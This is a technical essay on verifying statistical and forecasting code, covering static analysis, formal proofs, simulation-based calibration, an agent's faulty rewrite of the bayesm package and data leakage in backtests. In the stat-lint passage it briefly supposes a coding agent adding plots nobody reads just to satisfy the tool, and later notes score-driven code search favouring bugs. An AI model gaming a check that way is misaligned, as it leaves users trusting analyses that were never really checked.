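Code can also be checked without running it, by static analysis, so the conclusions don't depend on anyone choosing the right inputs. If a programmer declares that the death rate is per week and the recovery rate per day, then in a language that checks units, such as F#, code that adds them won't compile. That rules out the hospital model's first bug for all inputs, provided the declarations are right.

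A similar approach works for statistical assumptions. Student's t-test, which compares two averages, assumes among other things that the averages are normally distributed and the two groups have equal variance. If either assumption is false, the code still runs and returns a number. *The Fault in our Stats* (Turcotte and Mehta, 2025) presents stat-lint, a tool that records every assumption behind the statistical methods in a Python program, then looks for code that tests or plots the same data. If an analyst ran several tests on the same data, the tool also checks whether they used a stricter threshold for significance.

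Stat-lint found 996 assumptions in 90 analyses from Kaggle, a website where people share data and code. The analysts had not checked 68% of them. Only two of the 90 analyses corrected for multiple tests. One analysis ran 12 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05. Dividing that threshold by 12 made one of the reported differences between schools no longer significant. The tool's median time was under four seconds. By a manual count, it raised four false alarms, all in one analysis that passed its data through a function the tool could not follow.

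But stat-lint can detect only that the code draws a plot, not whether anybody looked at it. In 8 of 23 cases where an unsuitable test had changed the conclusion, the analyst had plotted the right data and used the test anyway. An agent told to satisfy the tool could easily add plots that nobody reads. A check of the data itself would be harder to evade. Turcotte and Wu's *Expressing and Checking Statistical Assumptions* (2025) has library developers attach the assumptions to their functions, so that the program checks them against the actual data when it runs. These checks can be very sensitive, however, and produce many unnecessary warnings.

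### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish a property for every input that satisfies stated assumptions. In the hospital model, for example, the number of patients should never be negative. The first equation is the same as

P(t) = (1 − r − m)·P(t−1) + a.

If r + m is at most 1 and neither admissions nor P(t−1) is negative, then P(t) can't be negative. Since the starting number isn't negative, no later day's number can be. A proof assistant such as Lean checks that each step of an argument like this follows logically. Other systems, such as Dafny, find many of the steps automatically.

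The property must be strong enough to expose the bug. The program that confuses weekly and daily rates never produces a negative number of patients, so checking for negative numbers would not reveal its error. To rule out all four bugs, the programmer would have to prove that the program's result equals the cost formula. Even that proof would assume one price per region, so the program would still have to check the price table when it runs.

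Early proofs of numerical programs required a lot of expert work. In 2013 Sylvie Boldo and colleagues published a proof for a short C program that simulates a vibrating string by solving the wave equation in small steps. They bounded the error from the steps and the error from rounding. They proved that the rounding errors mostly offset each other, so the total grows only with the square of the number of steps, rather than exponentially, as a naive analysis suggests it could.

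In 2017, Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill presented Certigrad, a machine-learning system with a proof in Lean that its random estimates of the gradient are correct on average. The system learns by repeatedly using these estimates to adjust its parameters and reduce its error. A mistake in a gradient is a typical silent error, because the system may still learn, only less well.

AI systems have greatly reduced the work of producing proofs. For *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave nine AI models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that the code met them. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with only 27% in Lean. For the Lean tasks based on NumPy's documentation, which are closest to statistical work, the figure was 7.6%.

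Those were models from 2025, and newer ones are far better. Fountoulakis and colleagues took 60 mathematical statements about numerical methods from recent research papers and had an agent try to prove each one six times in Lean. All 360 attempts succeeded. The statements were about methods rather than whole programs, but the result suggests that finding the proof is no longer the main obstacle. Lean's main library still has few suitable theorems for such proofs to build on. A keyword search of its roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas found 13 about the accuracy or convergence of numerical methods. Fountoulakis and colleagues are building a separate library to supply more.

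### Real numbers and computer numbers

Many proofs treat numbers as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Someone could prove that the one-pass formula gives the right variance, and the program would still compute the wrong variance for NIST's difficult dataset.

To cover rounding, a proof needs a model of the computer's arithmetic. The standard model states that each addition, subtraction, multiplication or division returns

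exact result × (1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

For double-precision numbers, u is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. Adding n positive numbers gives a relative error of at most roughly n·u, or about one part in ten billion for a million numbers. If the numbers have different signs and nearly cancel, the relative error can be much larger. The model also assumes that no result is too large or too small for the computer to represent properly. Fountoulakis and colleagues rely on this assumption for their bounds and have yet to establish when real programs satisfy it.

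*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a case where rounding breaks a proved property. The code implements LORD, a method for testing a long series of hypotheses while limiting the expected share of discoveries that are false. Each test uses up part of a budget, each discovery adds to it, and no test may use more than what remains. This last rule was proved for real numbers, but a search found inputs for which the rounded calculation exceeded the budget by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷.

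An excess of that size would never affect a scientific conclusion, but it makes the statement false for the actual program. Sargsyan repaired the proof by requiring the program to leave a small margin of the budget unspent, and proved that the rounded calculation then stays within budget for up to 10,000 tests. The study's settings left at least eight times the required margin.

Whole numbers can cause the same kind of trouble. An ordinary integer in C has a maximum value, and the language does not define what happens when a calculation exceeds it, whereas Python's integers have no maximum. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* describes asking three leading models of late 2025 to translate a C function that adds one to a number into Python. All three gave the direct translation, and none of their answers included a warning that the two versions behave differently at the maximum.

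### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that the code meets its formal specification, but not that the specification describes what the user wanted. Suppose the user wants a program that returns the largest number in a list, but specifies only that the result must not be negative. A program that always returns zero meets this specification, and a proof checker will correctly accept it.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, examined how much such proofs establish in practice. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write short programs in Dafny using a previously published method. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks, but 95% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be. For those programs, Dafny had checked only properties such as whether the program would finish. The method had not asked for a statement of the result, so the omissions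 are not evidence that the model was avoiding one. Still, a reader who saw only "99.1% verified" would probably assume that the programs were correct.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires each program to refer to a separate specification of the result. Between 11% and 15% of the programs it verified still failed tests that the system had not seen. Incomplete specifications are the most likely reason, although mistakes in the tests or in the software that translated the programs could also have contributed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, they also found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and that AI systems had translated another 15% badly from other languages.

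The hospital model's fourth bug could remain even after a formal proof. If the person who wrote the formal specification mistakenly thought that the ministry counted patients at the start of the day, the agent could prove that its program met the specification, and the projection would still be 2.3% too low. No proof assistant could detect this error, because it checks the program against the specification, not against what the ministry intended.

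People can still test a specification, for example by checking whether it rejects outputs known to be wrong. Mutation testing checks tests in a similar way, by planting errors in code to see whether the tests detect them. The weak specification above accepts zero as the largest number in the list 5, 3 and 7, which shows that it is incomplete. For the hospital model, the ministry could calculate the cost of a single day by hand and check that the specification gives the same figure.

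Fountoulakis and colleagues check the formal statements in their library before anyone tries to prove them. Agents that did not write a statement compare it with the textbook passage it came from, checking separately whether the statement implies the passage and whether the passage implies the statement. In the more thorough reviews, one agent translates the statement back into plain prose without seeing the textbook, and another compares that translation with the original passage. These checks still rely on judgement, and Fountoulakis and colleagues warn that separate reviewers can make the same mistake.

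## Testing with simulated data

A statistical program estimates quantities that nobody can observe directly, such as the effect of a medicine or an AI model's 50% time horizon. But with simulated data, an analyst can choose the true value first, generate data from it, and check whether the program recovers it.

### Recovering known values

Statisticians call this test parameter recovery, and METR could have used it on its time horizon code. The tester chooses a true horizon, say 10 hours, and a true slope. From these values, METR's formula gives the probability of success on each of the roughly 230 tasks, and the computer draws a success or failure with that probability. The tester runs the fitting code on these simulated results, and it returns an estimated horizon and a 95% interval. After repeating this a few hundred times with new random draws, the tester can calculate the code's bias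 and coverage.

The bias is the average estimate minus the true value. If the estimates have a standard deviation of σ and there are N simulated datasets, the calculated bias has a standard error of

σ / √N.

If a share C of the intervals contain the true value, the calculated coverage has a standard error of

√(C(1 − C) / N).

These are called Monte Carlo standard errors, and running more simulations reduces them. The 2017 tutorial *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods* calculates that estimating a coverage of 95% with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 simulated datasets. Of the 100 published simulation studies it reviews, 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors.

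Both bias and coverage are worth calculating, because errors can cancel out and make the coverage look correct. In the tutorial's main example, the computer simulates a 500-patient trial 1,600 times. The risk of an event, such as death, rises over time, but one of the fitted models assumes it is constant. This model underestimates the treatment effect by about 10%. Its 95% intervals still contain the true effect 96% of the time, because it also overestimates its standard errors by 11.5%.

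The true values chosen for the simulation determine which bugs the test can find. METR's unintended penalty flattened each curve around a point in the middle of the data. If the tester had chosen a true horizon near that point, the penalty would hardly have changed the estimate, and the code would have passed. A horizon of 10 hours, longer than most of the tasks, would have exposed the error.

The values 0 and 1 are often poor choices for the parameters of a simulation. Some software describes a normal distribution by its standard deviation, but textbooks usually give the variance. The tutorial mentions several good programmers who mixed them up. If the standard deviation is 1, so is the variance, and the test passes whichever one the program uses.

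The simulation can also have silent errors. Some programs reset the random number generator every time they run, so a thousand simulated datasets may be nearly identical and contain little more information than one. Some runs may also crash or fail to produce an estimate. These probably come from unusual datasets, so leaving them out can hide a bias or create one. According to the tutorial, losing even 1% of runs may matter to someone looking for a tiny bias.

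### How small a bias the test can find

Suppose the tester rejects the code if the average error is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Correct code then fails 5% of the time. To catch a real bias of size δ with 80% probability (a power of 80%), δ has to be 2.8 standard errors. That is the threshold of 1.96 plus 0.84, because a normally distributed average has an 80% chance of being no more than 0.84 standard errors below its expected value. Setting δ equal to 2.8σ/√N gives

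N = 7.84(σ/δ)².

| Bias | Simulated datasets needed for 80% power | Chance of catching it with 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 32 | 99.9% |
| 0.1σ | 784 | 17% |
| 0.05σ | 3,136 | 8% |
| 0.02σ | 19,600 | 5% |

With 100 datasets, code with a bias of 0.02σ is hardly more likely to fail than correct code.

METR's error was much larger than that. METR's confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, which implies a σ of about 0.35 on a logarithmic scale. A horizon that is 25% too high has a bias of 0.22 on that scale, or 0.63σ. About 20 simulated datasets would probably have been enough to catch this error, which lasted a year. Checking only coverage would have taken about 200 datasets, because a bias of this size lowers coverage only from 95% to 90%.

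A bias of 0.02σ is harmless in a single analysis, but with 100 times as much data, the same bias would usually be 0.2σ. A tester can therefore make such a bias easier to detect by simulating larger datasets. Finding the bug that drops the decimals from people's heights, for example, takes about 3,100 simulated people in total, whether in one dataset or in 31 datasets of 100.

A bias that shrinks quickly as the sample grows is harder to detect in larger datasets. For example, if the code divides by n instead of n − 1 when calculating a variance, catching the error takes about 140 datasets of 10 observations each, but nearly 16,000 datasets of 1,000. A sensible test therefore includes both small and large datasets.

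Running the AI-written code and a reference implementation on the same simulated datasets makes the test much more sensitive, because most of the random error cancels out when their estimates are compared. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.99, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.14σ, and detecting a bias of 0.02σ takes about 390 datasets instead of 19,600.

Each parameter tested adds another chance of a false alarm. With 20 parameters, dividing the 5% threshold by 20 solves this but nearly doubles the number of datasets needed.

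### Simulation-based calibration

Bayesian programs need a different version of the test. They start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before anyone looks at the data, and combine it with the data to get a posterior distribution. The posterior rarely has a simple formula, so the program usually returns many random draws from it. Such a program is called a sampler.

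A correct sampler can look wrong if the tester uses only one true value of a parameter. Suppose the parameter's prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the data consist of one measurement with a standard deviation of 1. The correct 95% interval contains the true value 99.4% of the time if that value is 0, but only 78% of the time if it is 2. Coverage is 95% only on average over true values drawn from the prior. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) makes the same point about Bayesian inference in general.

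A faulty sampler can also look right. In *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) consider code for this model that mistakenly sets both variances to 10 instead of 1. The centre of the posterior stays the same, but the interval becomes much wider, so it is more likely to contain the true value.

Their solution, simulation-based calibration (SBC), draws the true values from the prior:

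1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset using that value.
3. Run the sampler on the dataset and keep L independent draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many of these draws are smaller than the true value. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to L.
5. Repeat the first four steps many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the sampler is correct, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. To see why, consider a parameter θ and a dataset y. The probability of getting both is the same whether we draw the parameter first and then the data, or the data first and then the parameter:

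p(θ) · p(y | θ) = p(y) · p(θ | y).

The left side describes how the tester produced the true value and the dataset. The right side shows that, given the dataset, the true value is a random draw from the correct posterior. A correct sampler adds L more draws from the same distribution. If L is 3, there are four values, and the true one has a 25% chance of holding each rank from smallest to largest.

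The shape of the histogram helps identify the error. If the sampler's draws are too high, the true value is smaller than most of them, so low ranks are too common and the histogram slopes down. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value often lies outside it, and the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the true value is usually near the middle, and the histogram has a hump. The table gives examples for a normal posterior.

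| Sampler's posterior | Ranks in the lowest tenth | Ranks in the highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half a standard deviation too high | 22% | 4% | Slopes down |
| Half the correct width | 26% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Twice the correct width | 0.5% | 0.5% | Humped |

Talts and colleagues got a U shape when they simulated data using a prior with a standard deviation of 10 and fitted the model using a prior with a standard deviation of 1. Correct code can also pile up ranks at both ends if successive draws are similar. They often are in Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the most widely used kind of sampler, because it produces each draw by moving from the previous one. The tester should therefore keep only, say, every tenth draw, so that the remaining draws are nearly independent.

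SBC also has limited power to detect small errors. If a normal posterior is 0.1 standard deviations too high, the average rank falls by a little under 3% of its range, and detecting this with 80% power takes about 820 simulations. Each simulation requires a full run of the sampler, though many simulations can run in parallel.

A histogram of the ranks can miss a small error that a cumulative plot shows. Talts and colleagues used 1,000 simulations to test a fast approximate method for estimating how common HIV is in Kenya. The histogram looked fine, but a cumulative plot of the same ranks showed slightly too many low ones. They considered the approximation good enough for Kenya, where about 5% of people had HIV, but not for a country like Australia, where 0.1% did.

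The econometrician John Geweke proposed a similar test earlier, in 2004. It alternates between simulating data from the current parameter values and using the sampler to draw new parameter values given those data. If the sampler is correct, the parameter values follow the prior in the long run. But each new value tends to be close to the previous one, so it can take a very long time to distinguish a bug from slow convergence.

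In 2006 Samantha Cook, Andrew Gelman and Donald Rubin published a test closer to SBC. The test found the true value's position within the posterior but did not properly allow for the limited number of draws. When Talts and colleagues tried it on a linear regression that the software had fitted correctly, it wrongly indicated an error.

### Bugs that SBC misses

A sampler that ignores the data can pass simulation-based calibration. If it returns draws from the prior, they come from the same distribution as the true value, so the true value's rank among them is uniformly distributed. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem by also ranking a quantity that depends on the data. It recommends the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data given a parameter value. The data are usually more probable under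 the true value than under draws from the prior, so the true value's likelihood ranks too high. In the paper's example, this exposed the fault after a handful of simulations.

Code that ignores only part of the data is harder to catch. When the sampler left out one of three observations, ranking the likelihood exposed the fault reliably after about 20 simulations. When it left out one of 20, the evidence was still weak after 1,000 simulations. Ranking the likelihood of the missing observation alone worked fairly quickly, but a tester would already have to suspect that observation. Modrák and colleagues warn that an off-by-one error that drops one observation from a large dataset may be undetectable with a realistic amount of computing, though counting the rows would catch it immediately.

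SBC can also miss an error in how parameters are related, because it ranks one quantity at a time. Suppose two parameters have equally wide posteriors with a correlation of 0.8, but the sampler treats them as independent. Each parameter's ranks are uniform, but an interval for the sum of the two parameters is 25% too narrow. Ranking the sum or the likelihood exposes this error. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) uses 999 SBC simulations to check a model of decision-making. It acknowledges this gap and leaves a joint test for later work.

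The likelihood is not always the most sensitive quantity either. Modrák and colleagues tested three solutions to a problem from the user forum of Stan, a system for Bayesian modelling. The problem was to estimate several shares that add up to one and are sorted from smallest to largest. One solution calculated the shares from other variables, which requires a correction factor for how the calculation stretches or squeezes the range of values. The formula for this factor used the exponent K − 1 instead of K, where K is the number of shares.

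This error made the results somewhat biased but not absurd, and Modrák and colleagues think an informal check would probably have missed it. Ranking the smallest share exposed the error quickly, but ranking the likelihood took much longer to expose it because the error affected the prior rather than how the model used the data.

Passing SBC shows that a sampler works on average for datasets simulated from the prior, which may look quite different from the real one. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) propose a version that tests the sampler given the data the analyst has. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the simulations to correct the intervals. Correcting them makes sense for a method known to be approximate, but it could hide a bug that needs fixing.

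### How many AI-written samplers fail

In *AI4BayesCode*, Zou, Jiang and Chen (2026) measured how many AI-written samplers fail such checks. Their system uses a coding agent, in this case running Claude Opus 4.7, to turn a description of a Bayesian model into a sampler built largely from existing components. They first switched off most of the checks and had the agent write five samplers for each of 16 models. Only 43 of the 80 samplers passed a code review for more than 20 common mistakes, and only 28 of those also passed when run on simulated data.

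The review found no mistakes in 15 samplers that still failed the tests on simulated data. For one model, which looks for sudden changes in how often an event happens, four of the five samplers passed the review, but all four failed on simulated data. Some of the rejected samplers may have been inefficient rather than wrong, because the tests also reject samplers that explore the posterior too slowly.

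With the checks on and up to five attempts per model, the agent produced a sampler that passed for all 136 models. Where an existing implementation was available, nearly all the samplers agreed closely with it. Zou and colleagues still warn that the checks can miss silent errors. They recommend using the system for quick exploration and checking results further, if possible against established software, before relying on them.

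### The bayesm rewrite

One of the projects in Li and colleagues' field report shows in more detail which errors each kind of check finds. Economists and marketing researchers use the R package bayesm to study choices, such as which camera somebody would buy. In its hierarchical models, each person has their own coefficients, such as one for how much they care about price. The models also estimate each coefficient's average in the population and how much it varies between people. Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite much of the package in Rust, a faster language, often just by telling it to continue.

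The samplers are random, so the old and new versions could not match exactly. Bai and Ho compared the posterior means of the population averages, and the new version failed if any mean differed by more than 0.25 of the original's posterior standard deviation. This is a reasonable tolerance for a single analysis, because a shift of that size lowers the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 94%. The basic rewrite passed on a survey of 332 people about digital cameras, where the largest difference in any of the four comparisons was 0.237 standard deviations.

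The agents then added two extensions. One was a Rust version of bayesm.HART, an existing package that uses decision trees to predict people's coefficients from their characteristics. The other added Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a kind of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to move through it efficiently. This extension included the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of HMC that automatically chooses how far to move before each draw. Both extensions ran and produced plausible results, but between them they had three faults that could distort those results.

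| Fault | Check that exposed it | Checks that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed shrinkage constant in HART | Comparing each coefficient with the original | Correlation of all predictions with the original |
| Inverted mass matrix in HMC and NUTS | Convergence checks on a model with very different parameter widths | Convergence checks and comparison of means on models with similar widths |
| Wrong path in NUTS | SBC on a covariance parameter | Convergence checks and comparison of means |

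The HART extension's predictions for 946 people in a banking dataset had a 0.991 correlation with the original package's. But for 11 of the 14 coefficients, the average across people fell outside the tolerance. The coefficient for out-of-state banks was 1.2 standard deviations too low.

The correlation can be high despite such large errors because shifts and changes of scale don't affect it. If the program had halved every prediction, the correlation would have been exactly 1. The calculation also combined all 14 coefficients. If some are large and others small, both programs will reproduce that pattern, which raises the correlation even if each coefficient is somewhat wrong.

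The cause was how the extension shrank the trees' effects towards zero, which HART does to avoid fitting noise. The original package adjusts the shrinkage to the scale of each coefficient, which it estimates during the run. The agents had replaced this with one fixed number for all coefficients. Bai and Ho confirmed the cause by changing the number. For the out-of-state coefficient, the trees explained 6% of the variation between people with stronger shrinkage, 15% with the agents' setting and 27% with weaker shrinkage, compared with 21% in the original. A value between the agents' setting and the weaker one would have matched the original for this coefficient, but no single value could be right for all 14.

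SBC could easily have missed this fault. If the tester had simulated data from the agents' version of the model, with its fixed constant, the sampler would have been correct for that model, so the ranks would have been uniform. Finding the fault required comparing the agents' version with the original package or reading carefully about how the package works.

The inverted mass matrix was a simpler mistake. HMC uses a mass matrix to take large steps for parameters with a wide posterior and small steps for those with a narrow one. The sampler needed the variance of each parameter, but the agents' function returned one divided by the variance, so the parameter with the widest posterior got the smallest steps.

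The first tests used hierarchical choice models with four and eight coefficients, and the code passed both. The parameters in these models all had roughly the same width, so the mistake changed every step by about the same factor. The sampler adjusts its overall step size automatically, which cancelled out the mistake's effect.

The fault appeared in a model for counts, where one parameter's posterior was about nine times as wide as those of the main coefficients. This parameter barely moved throughout the run, while the coefficients jumped from one side of their posterior to the other. HMC can in principle reach the correct posterior even with badly chosen step sizes, but it may take far too long. Comparing the variation between several chains (separate runs of the sampler) with the variation within them can reveal this problem. The usual measure, R̂, should be close to 1. Bai and Ho required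 a value below 1.01, but the NUTS sampler reached 1.018.

The effective sample size, another common measure, could have misled them. It estimates how many independent draws a run is worth, and analysts usually want it to be high. Because the coefficients kept jumping back and forth, the HMC sampler's effective sample size for some of them was about 3.6 times the number of draws it had made. After the agents' function was corrected, the worst R̂ for NUTS was 1.001.

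SBC exposed the third fault, which was in how NUTS constructed its path. The histogram for a covariance parameter, which describes how coefficients vary between people, was clearly tilted. The comparison of means had missed the fault because it did not include the covariance parameters. The convergence checks had missed it because they only compare a sampler's chains with one another, and chains that share the same bias still agree.

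The package's standard sampler estimates the same covariances, so comparing the two sets of estimates might also have exposed the fault. The fault could matter, for example, to a company that wants to charge customers different prices. It needs to know how much their sensitivity to price varies, which it can't learn from the average, even if the average is correct.

A separate fault slowed the HART extension. The agents had reused a routine from bayesm that rebuilds a large matrix at every step. This adds little time with the few columns that bayesm normally uses, but HART increased the number to 44, and the extension ran 3.6 times slower than the original package. The fault did not change the results, and anyone who timed the program could notice it, so it was not a silent error. The corrected extension was 2.6 times faster than the original package.

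Bai and Ho then ran SBC on all the corrected samplers, with 500 to 1,000 simulations for each model, and found no clear departure from uniform ranks. That many simulations can reveal a bias of roughly 0.1 posterior standard deviations, but a much smaller one would probably go unnoticed. The basic rewrite had gone better than the extensions, partly because the agents could compare each function directly with the original.

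### When the simulator has the same mistake

Parameter recovery and SBC both compare a simulator with a program that estimates parameters. Modrák and colleagues point out that a failed test shows that the two don't match, but not which one is wrong. If both are based on the same misunderstanding, they match and the test passes.

Suppose the specification gives an effect a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 4, which means a standard deviation of 2. A coding agent writes both the simulator and the sampler in a language that expects the standard deviation, and enters 4 in both. The ranks are uniform, however many simulations the agent runs. Now suppose the real data alone suggest an effect of 3, with a standard error of 2. The correct posterior mean is

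3 × 4 / (4 + 4) = 1.5,

but the program gives

3 × 16 / (16 + 4) = 2.4,

which is 60% too high.

If someone else wrote the simulator and entered the correct value of 2, the simulator would no longer match the model. But the histogram would have only a slight hump, with about 8% of the ranks in each of the lowest and highest tenths, and noticing it would take roughly 1,000 simulations. Drawing one large sample from the prior and comparing its standard deviation with the specification is much quicker.

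Simulated data also contain only what somebody thought to include. In the survey that Nixon and colleagues used, an income of −1 means the income is missing. If the simulator never generates −1, a program that treats −1 as an income will recover every parameter correctly and then give wrong results on the actual survey. Analysts can catch problems like this by simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data, which is called a posterior predictive check in Bayesian statistics. A chart of the two sets of incomes would show a spike at −1 only in the survey data.

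## Forecasting bugs that make a model look more accurate

Forecasts seem easier to check than other model results because the outcome eventually becomes known. Analysts can check sooner by running a backtest, in which the code forecasts past dates and they compare its forecasts with what happened. Most bugs lower the accuracy score, which prompts someone to look for the cause, but some raise it, and few people investigate a high score. The usual cause of these inflated scores is data leakage, in which the code fits or tests the model with information that would not be available when the forecast is made.

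### How a one-day shift creates accuracy

Suppose an analyst asks a coding agent to forecast the daily change in an exchange rate from the average change over the previous five trading days. The changes are independent random draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nothing can predict them. The best forecast is always zero, with a mean squared error of 1.

The agent's code attaches each average to a date one day too early. The average it uses to forecast Friday's change therefore covers Monday to Friday, including the change it is supposed to forecast. The covariance between this average and Friday's change is 1/5, and so is the variance of the average. Their correlation is

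(1/5) / √(1/5) = 1/√5 ≈ 0.45.

A regression on the average then explains 20% of the variance and predicts the right direction 65% of the time, and both figures are believable.

In real use, tomorrow's change is not yet known, so the code can average only the last five days' changes, which are unrelated to tomorrow's. The mean squared error rises from 0.8 in the backtest to 1.2, which is worse than forecasting zero every day.

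| Check | Correct code | Code with the date shift |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained in the backtest | 0% | 20% |
| Same, after shuffling the original series | 0% | 20% |
| Same, after shuffling only the finished target column | 0% | 0% |
| Same, after delaying the inputs by one more day | 0% | 0% |
| Does deleting later data change a forecast? | No | Yes |

Shuffling the original series, or replacing it with random numbers, destroys any real pattern, so code that still forecasts well must have a leak. The shuffle has to come before the code calculates the averages, because shuffling only the finished column of changes to forecast also breaks the false link that the leak creates, and the faulty code passes. Small leaks take a lot of data to detect. With a 250-day average, the correlation would be only 0.06, and detecting it with 80% power would take about 2,000 days of data.

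Cutting off the data is a more sensitive test. The analyst picks a past forecast date, deletes all later data, and reruns the code. Correct code must give exactly the same forecast as before, so one date can be enough to expose a tiny leak. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) treats this independence from later data as a property to verify, borrowing the idea of non-interference from computer security.

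Delaying the inputs by one day can suggest a bug but can't prove one. The faulty code loses all its apparent accuracy, but correct code can lose accuracy too. If each day's value is 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, correct code explains 81% of the variance without the delay and 66% with it. If the factor is 0.3, the share explained by correct code falls from 9% to under 1%.

### Other bugs that raise the score

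Code can leak information about the future while it prepares the data. Many programs rescale their inputs before fitting a model. If the code divides a growing series by its highest value in the whole file, an early value of 0.5 reveals that the series will later double. The scaling should use only data from before the forecast.

Duplicate rows cause a different leak, because a random split can put one copy of a case in the training data and another in the test data. Suppose a model correctly predicts 70% of new cases and remembers every case it has seen. If 20% of the test cases are copies, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%. A search for repeated rows would find this leak, but shuffling the outcomes row by row would miss it because the two copies would get different outcomes.

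The code may also confuse forecast horizons. If a series moves in independent random steps, the typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large four weeks ahead as one week ahead. A program that scores one-week forecasts as four-week forecasts therefore halves the reported error. The analyst can check for this by printing a few forecasts, each with the date of the last data used and the date it is for.

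A bug in the scoring rule can make bad forecasts look best. Epidemic forecasters often use the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines scores for several intervals and is better when lower. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which y falls outside the interval).

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 for each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval. Entering 0.9 by mistake reduces the penalty to 2.2. If the outcome is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the correct interval extends 1.64 on either side of the mean. With the faulty penalty, the best-scoring interval extends only 0.13 on either side and contains the outcome 10% of the time. A hand calculation exposes the bug. If the interval is 10 to 20 and the outcome is 25, the score should be 10 +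 20 × 5 = 110, but the faulty code gives about 21.

Revised data can leak future information into a forecast even if every date in the code is right. Official figures often change as late reports arrive, and a file downloaded after the season contains the corrected values. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), estimates of Covid hospitalisations made during the season were mostly higher than those made at its end. The two sets of estimates were closer for influenza, whose data changed much less.

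To remove this leak, the analyst needs snapshots of the data as they stood on the forecast date. Cutting off the file at that date is not enough, because corrected figures keep their original dates. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) reports that the organisers of a US project that tracks Covid variants used such snapshots when they added baseline estimates for past dates.

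Leakage was common in research long before coding agents. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews from 17 fields that together had found it in 294 papers. One study had predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't give an error rate, because nobody drew a random sample of papers. They are probably too low for the fields they cover, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

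Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predicted civil wars. Four papers had reported that complex machine-learning models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method, but all four had leaks. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. A reader could not have found any of these leaks from the papers alone.

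### Calibration and live forecasts

Many forecasts give a range of possible outcomes with probabilities, and these should match how often the outcomes occur. The probability integral transform (PIT) checks this. For each forecast, the analyst calculates

u = F(y),

which is the probability the forecast gave to a result no higher than the actual outcome y. If the forecast is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, an outcome of 110 gives u = 0.84. With correct probabilities, the outcome falls below the forecast's 30% point 30% of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage, so a histogram of u should be flat. As in simulation-based calibration, a U shape means that the forecasts are too narrow and a hump that they are too wide. Forecasts for neighbouring weeks or regions tend to miss together, so 1,000 values may contain much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

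Code with a leak can still produce a flat histogram. The faulty exchange-rate code estimates its typical error from the backtest, so its intervals fit the backtest perfectly. In real use, its 90% intervals contain the outcome only 82% of the time.

Real comparisons can have this problem too. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) compares a flu model called Influpaint with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ensemble, which takes the median of many teams' forecasts. In the 2024–25 season, Influpaint's 90% intervals contained the outcome 85% of the time, compared with 76% for the ensemble's. But Influpaint used revised data, while the teams in the ensemble forecast in real time, so the revisions may explain some of the gap.

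Forecasts recorded before the outcome are the strongest test, because code cannot use a figure that does not exist yet. They expose leaks that nobody thought to look for. They also prevent selective reporting, as long as every recorded forecast counts. The CDC has collected flu forecasts this way since the 2013–14 season, as Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*. However, testing a seasonal model this way takes a season.

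Live tests matter even more if a language model makes the forecasts, because its training data may include the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) shows that an analyst cannot tell from backtest scores alone how much this inflates the scores, however many questions the test contains. To estimate the effect, the analyst needs a comparison, such as between scores on questions from just before and just after the end of the model's training data.

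### Google's search for better forecasting code

An AI system can now write thousands of forecasting programs and keep the one with the best score. Such a search favours good ideas, but it also favours any bug that raises the score. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe Google's version, Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). A language model rewrites a program, a computer runs and scores the new version, and ERA chooses which program to rewrite next. It chooses the one with the highest value of

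r + (1/K) × √N / (1 + V).

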